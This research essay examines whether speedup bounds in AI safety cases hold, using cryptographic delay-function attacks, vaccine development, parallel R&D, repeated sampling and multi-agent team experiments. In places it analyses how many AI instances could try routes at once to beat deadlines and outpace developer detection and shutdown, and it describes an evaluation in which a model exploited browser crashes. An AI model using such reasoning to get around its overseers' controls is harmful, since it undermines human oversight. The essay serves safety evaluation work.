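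One use is to run fair lotteries. The Ethereum blockchain regularly draws lots to decide who adds the next entries to its shared ledger. Thirty-two participants each contribute a value, and the combined values determine the draw. Whoever contributes last can try several values and submit the one that gives the best result for them. If calculating the result took long enough, the last contributor would have to submit a value without knowing the result.

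Ethereum's researchers designed a function called MinRoot for this purpose. In each round, a computer adds two numbers and takes the fifth root of the sum, working with remainders after division by a fixed 77-digit prime. The computer runs about a trillion rounds. The usual way to take the root is to raise the number to a huge power, which takes about 254 squarings in a row. Checking a root is much easier because it only requires raising the answer to the fifth power. The company Supranational built a chip that completed a round in 230 nanoseconds, so a trillion rounds would take almost three days.

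The designers assumed that parallel work could not speed up calculating a root, and that nobody could skip rounds. They claimed that even an attacker with 2<sup>128</sup> processors could be at most twice as fast as an honest user.

In 2023 the Ethereum Foundation invited leading cryptographers to attack MinRoot, and within three days they had refuted the assumption about roots. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*, published the full analysis, which also covers two related functions called Sloth++ and Veedo. The attack relies on the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots:

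1. Before the contest starts, calculate the fifth roots of many small primes and store them.
2. Given a number x, have each processor choose its own random number r and multiply x by the fifth power of r.
3. Check whether the result is a product of small primes. For most processors it is not, and they discard it.
4. When a processor gets a usable result, multiply the stored roots of its prime factors together and divide by r. The answer is the fifth root of x.

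The attack avoids the 254 successive squarings. One version calculates a root 3.7 times faster than the standard method, using about 34 million processors and a very large memory. With about 540 million processors the speedup is 20, and with about 25 quadrillion it is 42. At a speedup of 42, the three-day calculation would take less than two hours.

Physical limits may prevent anyone from building such a machine. All the processors have to receive each new number and report back before the next round begins. Light travels about 70 metres in 230 nanoseconds, so Biryukov and colleagues calculate that a machine twice as fast as the chip would have to fit inside a sphere 35 metres across. Cooling would limit it to roughly a trillion processors, far fewer than the 25 quadrillion needed for the largest speedup, and they expect practical engineering to set much lower limits. Their speed figures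 mostly leave out communication time.

The design partly succeeded, because the attack shortens each round without skipping any and needs tens of millions of processors for less than a fourfold speedup. But the designers' central claim was wrong in principle, even though they had chosen every step of the function solely to make it sequential. An analyst who estimates the sequential core of a real project has much less control over the task and usually knows it less well.

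The idea behind the attack was also old. Adleman and Kompella had described using such products of small primes for parallel calculation in a 1988 paper. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues suggest that nobody had applied the idea because using huge numbers of processors for a small gain is wasteful, so researchers had hardly explored it. They advised against using delay functions in Ethereum for the time being. Waste may deter an AI developer less, because most of its AI instances would otherwise be idle during a project's sequential steps.

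### Delay functions that have survived

The best-known surviving design uses repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by N, and repeats this on the result perhaps a billion times. N is the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA encryption. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the design in 1996 for time-lock puzzles, of which LCS35 is the most famous. No one has published a way to break the design.

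The support for treating repeated squaring as sequential is stronger than it was for MinRoot. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, cite a proof by Rotem and Segev that speeding up repeated squaring is as hard as factoring N, for any method that uses only general arithmetic operations. The proof doesn't cover methods that exploit particular features of the numbers, as the attack on MinRoot did by looking for numbers with small prime factors. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), which builds a defence against fake online identities on repeated squaring, therefore lists it as an assumption that the squaring is sequential.

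Anyone who knows the two primes can skip almost all of the sequence. If N has 2,048 binary digits, they can use the primes to reduce the enormous exponent and then need only about two thousand squarings instead of a billion. The length of the sequential core therefore depends on what the person doing the calculation knows, which is why someone has to generate N and then destroy the primes. Ethereum's researchers started with this design but moved to the less-studied MinRoot after an audit found an attack on their procedure for generating N.

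Progress in factoring would weaken these designs. Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that AI agents had found cheaper attacks on older, shorter keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Rumours of a much faster factoring method also circulated that month, but according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), no laboratory had published one by 28 November.

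Another surviving approach repeatedly applies a hash function, which scrambles its input. This is provably sequential if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, but Biryukov and his colleagues point out that no real hash function does.

### Overlapping the stages of vaccine development

Vaccine makers used to complete laboratory design, animal tests, three phases of human trials, regulatory review and large-scale manufacturing one after another, which often took ten years or more. The fastest had been the mumps vaccine, which US regulators licensed in 1967 after about four years. An analyst in 2019 could have cited decades of evidence for treating those stages as a sequential core, and would have ruled out a new vaccine within a year.

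Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus by 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna then moved through the stages as follows:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the vaccine's genetic sequence |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose in the phase 1 trial |
| 29 May | Moderna announces the first doses in phase 2 |
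| 27 July | Phase 3 begins, with phases 1 and 2 still running |
| 11 August | The US government orders 100 million doses |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first efficacy result |
| 18 December | US regulators authorize emergency use |

Pfizer and BioNTech went further and merged phases 2 and 3 into one trial, which also began on 27 July. Some of the order was necessary, because nobody could responsibly give a vaccine to 30,000 people without early results on safety and dose from a small group. But those early results were enough to start phase 3 before the smaller trials finished.

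The largest overlap was in manufacturing. Making a dose requires a recipe, equipment and materials, but not proof that the vaccine works. Companies had waited for that proof because they could lose a great deal of money by mass-producing a vaccine that failed. Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme announced on 15 May 2020, paid several companies to start large-scale production before the trial results. Pfizer took the same risk with its own money. US regulators authorized its vaccine on 11 December, the first shipments left the factory two days later, and vaccinations began the day after that.

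Some of the bets failed. On 11 December 2020 the University of Queensland and its partner CSL abandoned a vaccine that caused false positives in HIV tests, and Australia gave up an order for 51 million doses. Merck dropped both of its candidates the following month.

More money could not shorten every step of vaccine development. Moderna's two doses had to be 28 days apart, and Pfizer's 21. In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. For Moderna these waits add up to about three months, and recruiting more volunteers would not have reduced them.

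A third wait was different because a larger trial could have shortened part of it. The phase 3 trials could not measure how well a vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught the disease, and Moderna had planned its final analysis for 151 cases. With twice as many volunteers, the cases would have arrived about twice as fast. Someone looking only at the calendar would see several months of waiting and might well mistake all of it for part of the sequential core.

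### How people shorten a sequence

Regrouping works for running totals because partial sums can be grouped in any way without changing the result. Many chains of steps lack this property. For example, if each experiment in a project determines the design of the next, there may be no useful partial result to prepare in advance.

People can sometimes begin the next step anyway by guessing the result of the current one. Suppose the 100 sequential hours in the example project consist of ten 10-hour steps. Each ends in a yes or a no, and later steps depend only on those answers. One instance can run the first step while two others run the two possible versions of the second, four run the versions of the third, and so on. This takes 1,023 instances and finishes in 10 hours instead of 100, though almost all of the instances do work that turns out to be irrelevant.

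The number of instances needed rises quickly with the number of possible outcomes per step. With ten outcomes per step, 1,111 instances cover only four steps, and if the outcomes are open-ended, covering them all is impossible. But good guesses help a lot. An instance that predicts each outcome correctly nine times in ten will average nine correct predictions before its first mistake, and only the work after the mistake is wasted. Guessing ahead is most useful when mistakes take little computation to detect, as with MinRoot, where an attacker can check a root with a few multiplications.

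Accepting a less certain answer can also remove sequential work. Lovász's random test for bipartite matching avoids the classical method's long sequence of steps, but it occasionally misses a complete pairing that exists. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) describes a version in which the chance of a miss is at most 1%. Running three independent tests at the same time reduces that chance to at most one in a million.

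Vaccine regulators made a similar tradeoff. The phase 3 trials were meant to follow volunteers for about two years, but emergency authorization required only a few months of data. Pfizer's vaccine received full US approval on 23 August 2021, more than eight months after people began using it.

Finally, some sequential work only has to happen once. MinRoot's attackers can calculate their stored roots before the contest and use them in every round. Moderna could settle on a vaccine sequence two days after seeing the genome partly because researchers had already spent years learning, from the related MERS virus, how to keep a key viral protein in the right shape. An evaluator who times one instance starting from nothing may therefore count sequential work whose results an attacker could take from a published paper or an earlier project.

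### Why people misread serial fractions

A worker who does a project alone does one step at a time, so a record of the work will look completely sequential. Amdahl's figures had the same limitation because they came from computers that mostly ran one instruction after another. He could count the housekeeping instructions, but he had to use his judgment about whether they needed to run in sequence.

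The same problem arises with a transcript of a single AI agent. Every action follows another, and the agent has access to all of its earlier work, so it is hard to tell which earlier results a given action used. An analyst has to work this out for each step, which takes much longer than adding up the hours.

People who have only ever had a few workers will also tend to overestimate the serial fraction, because they have had less reason to look for ways to reduce it. Removing a 1% serial fraction makes a program only about 3% faster on four processors, but more than 11 times faster on 1,024. Gustafson and his colleagues write that having 1,024 processors forced them to re-examine every sequential part of their programs. Nobody yet has much experience of organizing thousands of AI instances, so this bias probably affects estimates for them too.

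Analysts can also go wrong by describing a project too coarsely. Suppose they divide the 100 sequential hours into five 20-hour steps, each using results from the one before. If each step needs only what the previous one produces in its first five hours, such as an outline or a list of measurements, then a new step can start every five hours. All five steps finish after 40 hours, and the ceiling on speedup rises from 10 to 25. This requires no new method, since the analysts had overestimated how much of each step must be finished before the next can start.

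Caution about money, as with the vaccine factories, may be the easiest cause to overlook. Waiting for a result before spending on the next stage is sensible for most organizations, and over time it can come to look like a technical requirement. An organization or person with a large budget, or with no need to make a profit, may start the next stage without waiting for the result.

### Bounds that have held

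These cases are all well known because they surprised people. Projects that turn out to be as sequential as expected don't attract attention, so a collection of famous reversals makes sequential bounds look weaker than they are.

Some bounds in complexity theory have survived for a long time. Maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network of pipes or roads, has been known to be P-complete since 1982. According to *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (2026), methods whose number of steps does not depend on the capacities still face a barrier. Their longest chain of dependent steps grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, and a clear improvement would be a breakthrough.

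*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) reports a similar barrier for degeneracy, a measure of how densely a network is connected. The simple method repeatedly removes the point with the fewest connections, which takes about n steps for n points. No known parallel method reduces the number of steps even to n<sup>0.99</sup>.

Some celebrated reversals also matter less in practice than in theory. The complexity theorist Eric Allender, commenting on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, called the new matching result extremely interesting but doubted it would lead to faster parallel programs.

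Estimating how often such bounds fail requires counting failed attempts to beat them as well as successes. Such counts are rare, but one is available for OpenAI's October release of AI proofs, which solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) pointed out in *Open No More* that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Those were open problems of all kinds, so the figure does not estimate how often sequential bounds fail. Nobody appears to have compiled a list of tasks that experts judged sequential and checked how many of those judgements still hold.

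The survival of an assumption that a task is sequential is also weak evidence unless people have tried hard to break it. The assumption about roots that MinRoot relied on dates from a 2015 design called Sloth. It went unbroken for eight years, until a group of experts worked on it together and broke it in three days. Experts have probably never spent even three days testing whether the supposedly sequential core of a typical dangerous project really is sequential.

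## Many routes tried at once

Suppose the analysts are right that the 1,000-hour project contains 100 hours of steps that must happen in order, and that nobody will ever shorten them by reorganizing the work. They have still bounded only one route, meaning one way of reaching the outcome, with its own steps and dependencies. A safety case has to cover every route to the outcome. With a thousand instances running, those left idle during the sequential hours can try other routes, and only one of them has to succeed.

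With a 50-hour deadline, this route is too slow for any group. But suppose there are also 60 other routes, each of which takes 30 hours and has a 5% chance of working. An instance working alone would sensibly ignore them. A group can try all 60 at once, and if their chances are independent, at least one works about 95% of the time, with 20 hours to spare. The bound on the original route is still correct, but it no longer shows that a group can't meet the deadline.

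### Better odds and earlier finishes

Trying many routes raises the chance of success and makes the first success come sooner. A group can have either gain without the other.

Coverage is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each of n attempts independently succeeds with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as in the naive risk model that Clymer and colleagues describe. With a 2% chance per attempt, 200 attempts succeed at least once about 98% of the time. No attempt runs faster, so a bound on speedup does not limit this gain.

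The time saved comes from random variation in how long attempts take. Suppose 20 independent routes each take an exponentially distributed time averaging 100 hours. An unfinished attempt then has about a 1% chance of finishing in the next hour, however long it has already run. With 20 attempts under way, the chance that one finishes in the next hour is close to 20%, and the first finishes after 5 hours on average.

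Few real projects could finish almost immediately, even with luck. If every route takes a fixed 40 hours plus a random time averaging 60 hours, then on average one route still takes 100 hours, but the first of 20 finishes after 40 + 60/20 = 43 hours.

| Independent attempts | Coverage at 2% each | First finish, no minimum (hours) | First finish, 40-hour minimum (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
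| 5 | 10% | 20 | 52 |
| 20 | 33% | 5 | 43 |
| 50 | 64% | 2 | 41.2 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.5 | 40.3 |

Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, derived this rule for programs that always give a right answer but take an unpredictable time to find it. They predicted how much time racing copies of such a program would save, then ran the races on three standard puzzles. The predictions were close for up to 100 processors and off by about 20% for up to 256.

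With a minimum time x and a random part averaging m, the speedup from n attempts is:

S = (x + m) / (x + m/n)

This is Amdahl's formula again, with the minimum time as a share of the average time (40% in the example) in place of the serial fraction, so the speedup can never exceed 2.5. But the two fractions measure different things. Even if each attempt were one unbroken chain of steps, with a serial fraction of 1 and therefore a bound of no speedup, the group would still finish in 43 hours instead of 100.

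So only the minimum remains of the serial bound. To use it, an analyst needs the shortest minimum among all the routes that might work, including those nobody has thought of yet. The analyst can't get that number from the length of the best-known route.

### Research projects with several routes

Richard Nelson, an economist who had been at the RAND Corporation, published an influential analysis of this problem in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes his example of an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The air force can build several prototypes at once and develop the best.

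| Prototypes built at once | Average total cost ($ million) | Average time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 88 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 |

A second prototype saves money as well as time, because it often spares the air force from developing a poor design. After that, each extra prototype costs more and saves less. However many prototypes the air force builds, the project takes at least 40 months, the time a good design takes from start to finish.

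Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. A parallel strategy therefore usually saves time but costs more. Scherer finds that it is worth funding more routes when success is more valuable or each route is less likely to work.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that pursuing several approaches in parallel makes sense when the technical advance sought is large, there is real doubt about which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's researchers thought the benefit of extra routes fell quickly beyond three or four, but their prototypes cost millions of dollars. An extra attempt by an AI instance takes some computing time, so the sensible number of attempts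 is probably much higher.

Nelson's example in 1959 was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recounts that in 1942 the project's leaders had five candidate methods for producing the material they needed. James Conant, one of those leaders, wrote that all five looked equally promising and warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

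According to Scherer, officials expected each of the five methods to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. The methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One of the two favourites of December 1941 proved intractable, and officials cancelled its plant less than a year later. An analyst who had carefully calculated that method's minimum time would have bounded a route that nobody completed.

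By the spring of 1944, all the remaining methods were behind schedule. The leaders revived one they had set aside as less promising, then linked the methods so that the output of one became the input of the next. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel research missed this because they pictured the routes as rivals in a race. First-finisher arithmetic also treats the routes as separate, but a group can combine partial results from routes that would each have been too slow alone.

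One famous success can't show how often this strategy works. The project also had a wartime budget, and Lenfle thinks its managers would probably have done more basic research first if the work had been less urgent.

### Repeated attempts by AI models

The simplest version of the strategy for AI models is to give a model the same problem many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. These models are all far weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date, but the way the share of solved problems grew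 with more attempts is still informative.

Coverage grew much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each software issue on every attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues and 250 would have solved practically all of them. They actually solved 30% and 56%. Issues differ in difficulty, so once the first few attempts have solved the easy ones, most later attempts go to issues the model has very little chance of solving. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the formula always overestimates coverage when difficulty varies.

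*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the usual shape of the curve. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1/k per attempt. If the share of problems with a chance below p is proportional to p<sup>α</sup> when p is small, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k<sup>−α</sup>. The exponent α depends on how many very hard problems there are. Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts when α = 0.5, and about ten times as many when α = 0.3.

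These curves describe averages over many problems, but a safety case may depend on just one. The simple formula works well for a single problem with a fixed chance of success. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model's success rate on each problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it would therefore have a 95% chance of solving it at least once in about 3,000 attempts.

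It is hard to find out whether the chance of success is one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that companies and regulators now need forecasts of success over many attempts, because repeated tries can raise a low success rate to almost 100%. It adds that measuring success over that many attempts directly can be prohibitively expensive.

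Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, used the 2024 results for a Llama model on competition mathematics to calculate what an evaluator with 16 attempts per problem could have inferred about 1,000 attempts. Even with an unlimited number of problems, the evaluator could only have placed the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts between 0.003% and 7.6%. The true figure was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. Adding problems makes the estimate for 16 attempts more precise, but learning much about the rare successes requires more attempts per problem.

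### Do copies of one model think alike?

Defenders of the safety argument can reply that copies of a model are not independent workers. They all come from the same training, so they tend to have the same ideas and get stuck in the same places, and a thousand copies may do no better than one.

The simple coverage formula can seriously overestimate how many tasks repeated attempts will solve. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 30% of tasks and no chance on the other 70%, its average success rate is 15%, and the formula predicts that 20 attempts will solve 96% of tasks. But coverage cannot exceed 30%, however many attempts the copies make, because no copy can solve the other 70%.

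Some real results appear to show such a ceiling. In the 2024 data that Singh and Singh analyzed, a Llama model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 competitive programming problems, so its coverage stopped at 38%. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. But 10,000 failures can't prove that a task is impossible. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt could easily fail 10,000 times in a row, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a million attempts.

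Statisticians convert correlated observations into an "effective" number of independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.48 for one Llama model on the competition mathematics problems, so ten thousand attempts per problem are equivalent to only about two independent ones. A developer who concluded from this that ten thousand copies are no more dangerous than two would be overstating the objection.

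Bay and Yearick stress that the ceiling on the effective number of attempts doesn't apply to coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. The effective number concerns how precisely the attempts measure average accuracy. The model solved 27% of the problems on an average attempt. Two independent attempts at that rate would solve 47%, but the model's coverage after 10,000 attempts was 98%.

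Different models also share many mistakes, so using several may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds only modest diversity among models from 20 providers.

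A group of models can answer more questions than its best member, even when the models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

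Researchers disagree about how alike models are on open-ended tasks, which more closely resemble the search for a new route. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to the same open-ended requests. "Hivemind" here means sameness, not the pooled intelligence that Clymer and colleagues worried about. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average, and some wordings were identical. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of this similarity arises simply because the models are answering the same request. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real, but they find that changing the prompt reliably makes the responses more varied, so an operator can use the prompt to get more variety.

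An evaluation Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates both sides. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 50 categories of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser, whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed. The model had to use a crash to take control of the program, in a test setting that lacked several of the browser's normal defences. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all.

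Almost every successful trial relied on the same two flaws, even when the model started from a different category, so the 50 starting points were far from being 50 independent routes. Anthropic then removed the crashes caused by those two flaws and repeated the test. The model still succeeded through other flaws, and it used four distinct flaws across both versions of the test.

The copies had converged because they all recognized the most promising options, and other routes appeared only when those options were removed. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after the removal. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that it had also identified the two best options but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the rest more thoroughly once they were gone. Similar behaviour across copies is therefore poor evidence that a model has only one route. Evaluators learn more by blocking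 the favourite route and testing again.

### Recognizing a success

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. In the study by Brown and colleagues, a Llama model's coverage of mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4% when the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000. The researchers also chose one answer per problem, by taking the most common answer or by using another model to score the answers. The largest improvement from either method was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

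Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, as attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose it, even as the chance that at least one attempt is right approaches 100%. In their data from the 500 mathematics problems, coverage reached 88% after 256 attempts, but voting levelled off at 45%.

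How much protection this offers depends on the task. A test suite can check a program, and a proof checker can check a proof. In the Firefox evaluation, the model either gained control or did not. For tasks like these, a group can use nearly all of its coverage. A research group looking for a sound theory, with no experiment to test it, would get much less from a thousand candidates.

Sometimes the only way to check a plan is to carry it out. A failure may then alert the developer, who can shut the instances down, as in Clymer and colleagues' detection model. Shutting them down helps less if all the attempts start together, because the first failure may come too late to stop the others.

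Slow checks can also restore a limit on speed. Suppose 200 instances each produce a candidate, only one candidate works, and a single test rig takes 10 hours to check each one. Finding the right one takes about 1,000 hours on average, and more instances would only lengthen the queue. With 200 rigs, it takes 10 hours. If the check is a program that runs in seconds, there is hardly any queue.

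## Experiments with teams of AI agents

The serial-fraction bound concerns instances that share a project, unlike repeated attempts at a problem, which need no teamwork. How much the instances gain from sharing the project depends partly on how well they organize themselves. Researchers have measured this with teams of agents, which are instances that can use tools and act over many steps. Some researchers fixed the order of the work in advance, while others let the agents decide how to work.

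### Teams with a fixed order of work

The most direct test of Amdahl's law on AI agents is *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, which Elizabeth Mieczkowski and four colleagues published in March 2026. They gave teams of one to five agents three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each job had 20 subtasks, each requiring one Python function. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

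Some of the subtasks formed a chain in which each function used the one before, and the rest were independent. The mathematics job, for example, began with a function that adds two numbers, and later functions calculated the sum of a list, the mean and the variance. The chain contained 2 subtasks in the highly parallel version of each job, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version. If every subtask counts equally, the shares of the work that can run in parallel are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The researchers timed five runs of each combination.

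In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance and gave the whole chain to one agent. The speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with the largest gains in the highly parallel version and almost none in the highly serial one.

In the highly parallel version, the teams fell significantly short of Amdahl's bound, which rises from 1.82 for two agents to 3.57 for five. The paper gives a figure of 2.19 for these teams, probably their average speedup. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams accounted for most of the shortfall, and the Claude teams were not significantly below the bound. Teams on the highly serial version averaged a speedup of 1.13, close to the bound of 1.11 to 1.19. They used almost six times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as a single agent.

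As with the ten instances in the 1,000-hour project, Amdahl's figure is not a true limit for teams this small, since one agent worked through the chain while the others did the rest. If all subtasks take equally long, work and span give higher limits:

| Version | Subtasks in the chain | Amdahl's figure, five agents | Limit from work and span, five agents | Ceiling for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
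| Highly parallel | 2 of 20 | 3.57 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 of 20 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

So the Claude teams may have matched the paper's bound and still had room to improve.

A more serious limitation is that this experiment could hardly have contradicted Amdahl's law, because no team could reorganize the job. The researchers wrote the subtasks, decided which depended on which and told the agents not to divide them further. Their software also stopped agents from claiming a subtask until the earlier ones in its chain were complete. The experiment measures how far real teams fall short of a known limit, but it doesn't test whether an analyst could find that limit for an ordinary project, where, as Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to infer or discover the dependencies.

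One message in the paper's appendix suggests that even these dependencies were partly artificial. A Claude agent in a team of four reported 13 times in a row that it was waiting for subtask 5, although "All code for tasks 6–16 is written and tests pass". The instructions specified every function's name, inputs and expected behaviour in advance, so an agent could write the variance function, which calls the mean function, before anybody had written the mean function. If the message was accurate, eleven subtasks in a supposedly sequential chain were ready and only needed the software to record subtask 5 as complete. An analyst who trusted the declared dependencies would have estimated the job's serial fraction at 80%.

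### Teams that organize themselves

The agent's message came from the second experiment, in which agents chose their own subtasks. The median speedup was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. When the program assigned the work, the median speedup was 1.36.

The agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished work and started functions too early. In one run, all three agents claimed the first subtask, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to use three. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents also sent more messages as teams grew, and many of the messages achieved nothing. Even in one run with assigned work, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, including several that congratulated a teammate on finishing a subtask.

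Self-organized teams coped better with slow members because other agents could pick up unfinished work. The median wait for the slowest agent in a round was 1.4 seconds in these teams and 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned work.

The speedups for self-organized teams may be overstated. Only these teams ever ran out of rounds before finishing. The researchers retried those runs, 91 times in total, and excluded the ones that still failed.

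Poor organization might keep a thousand agents from achieving much, but developers may not be able to rely on this limit because they now train models to organize agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator, a lead agent that creates sub-agents and divides the work among them. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its allowed number of steps, such as searching many sources or analyzing long documents. The instructions never told the model to work in parallel, but doing so made the tasks much easier to finish.

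*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes how Moonshot rewarded the model during training. The main reward was for doing the task well. Two further rewards, for working in parallel and for finishing, shrank as training went on. Moonshot has not published the full method, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the result, according to the survey.

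Moonshot reports on the Kimi website that its system can use up to 100 sub-agents, which cut execution time by a factor of up to 4.5. If one job had used all 100 and finished 4.5 times sooner, Amdahl's formula would put its serial fraction at 21%. That would be a poor estimate of the sequential core, because duplicated and unevenly divided work also reduce speedup, as short loops did on the Sandia machine. The next version, K2.6, allows 300 sub-agents.

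Using more agents does not guarantee that a task finishes sooner. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task and recorded how many sub-agents ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model ran sub-agents in parallel much more readily than the other models, but the time saved depended on how well an orchestrator divided the work. Good orchestrators avoided needless waiting and repetition.

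*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that research a question online. If one sub-agent has a much longer job than the rest, launching more sub-agents does not help, because the team still has to wait for that job to finish. In this work, the lead agent and the sub-agents trained together and received rewards only for the final result.

Both studies calculate speedup by comparing the team with a run in which the team's own actions happen one after another, not with a single agent doing the task. If a lead agent takes 10 steps and its four sub-agents, working in parallel, take 40, 10, 10 and 10, the team takes 80 steps in total and the longest path is 50, so the calculated speedup is 80/50, or 1.6. Adding ten sub-agents that each spend 10 steps repeating what others have done raises the total to 180 and the speedup to 3.6, but the answer arrives no sooner.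 For this reason, *From Delegation to Coordination* considers speedup alongside the quality of the answer, the longest path and the number of tokens.

### Success rates under a fixed budget

A team may also succeed more or less often than one agent. The main evidence that teams do worse on sequential work comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which Mieczkowski and her colleagues cite. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organization. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, they reported to a lead agent. In the third, they debated as equals. In the fourth, they had a leader and also messaged each other directly. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same throughout.

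| Benchmark | Single agent's average success rate | Reported change with a team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

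Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and business operations. They did worst at crafting in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team gave the lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work. Across all the benchmarks, the average change from using a team was −0.3%.

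Extra agents made the sequential crafting task harder, which seems to support the safety argument, but the experiment can't show that a thousand instances with a full budget each would do worse than one. The researchers gave a whole team the same budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, and the team's messages had to come out of it. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each member has too little left for its own reasoning. Fixing the budget is a fair way to decide how to use a given amount of computing power, but a developer who runs a thousand instances normally gives each one its own budget.

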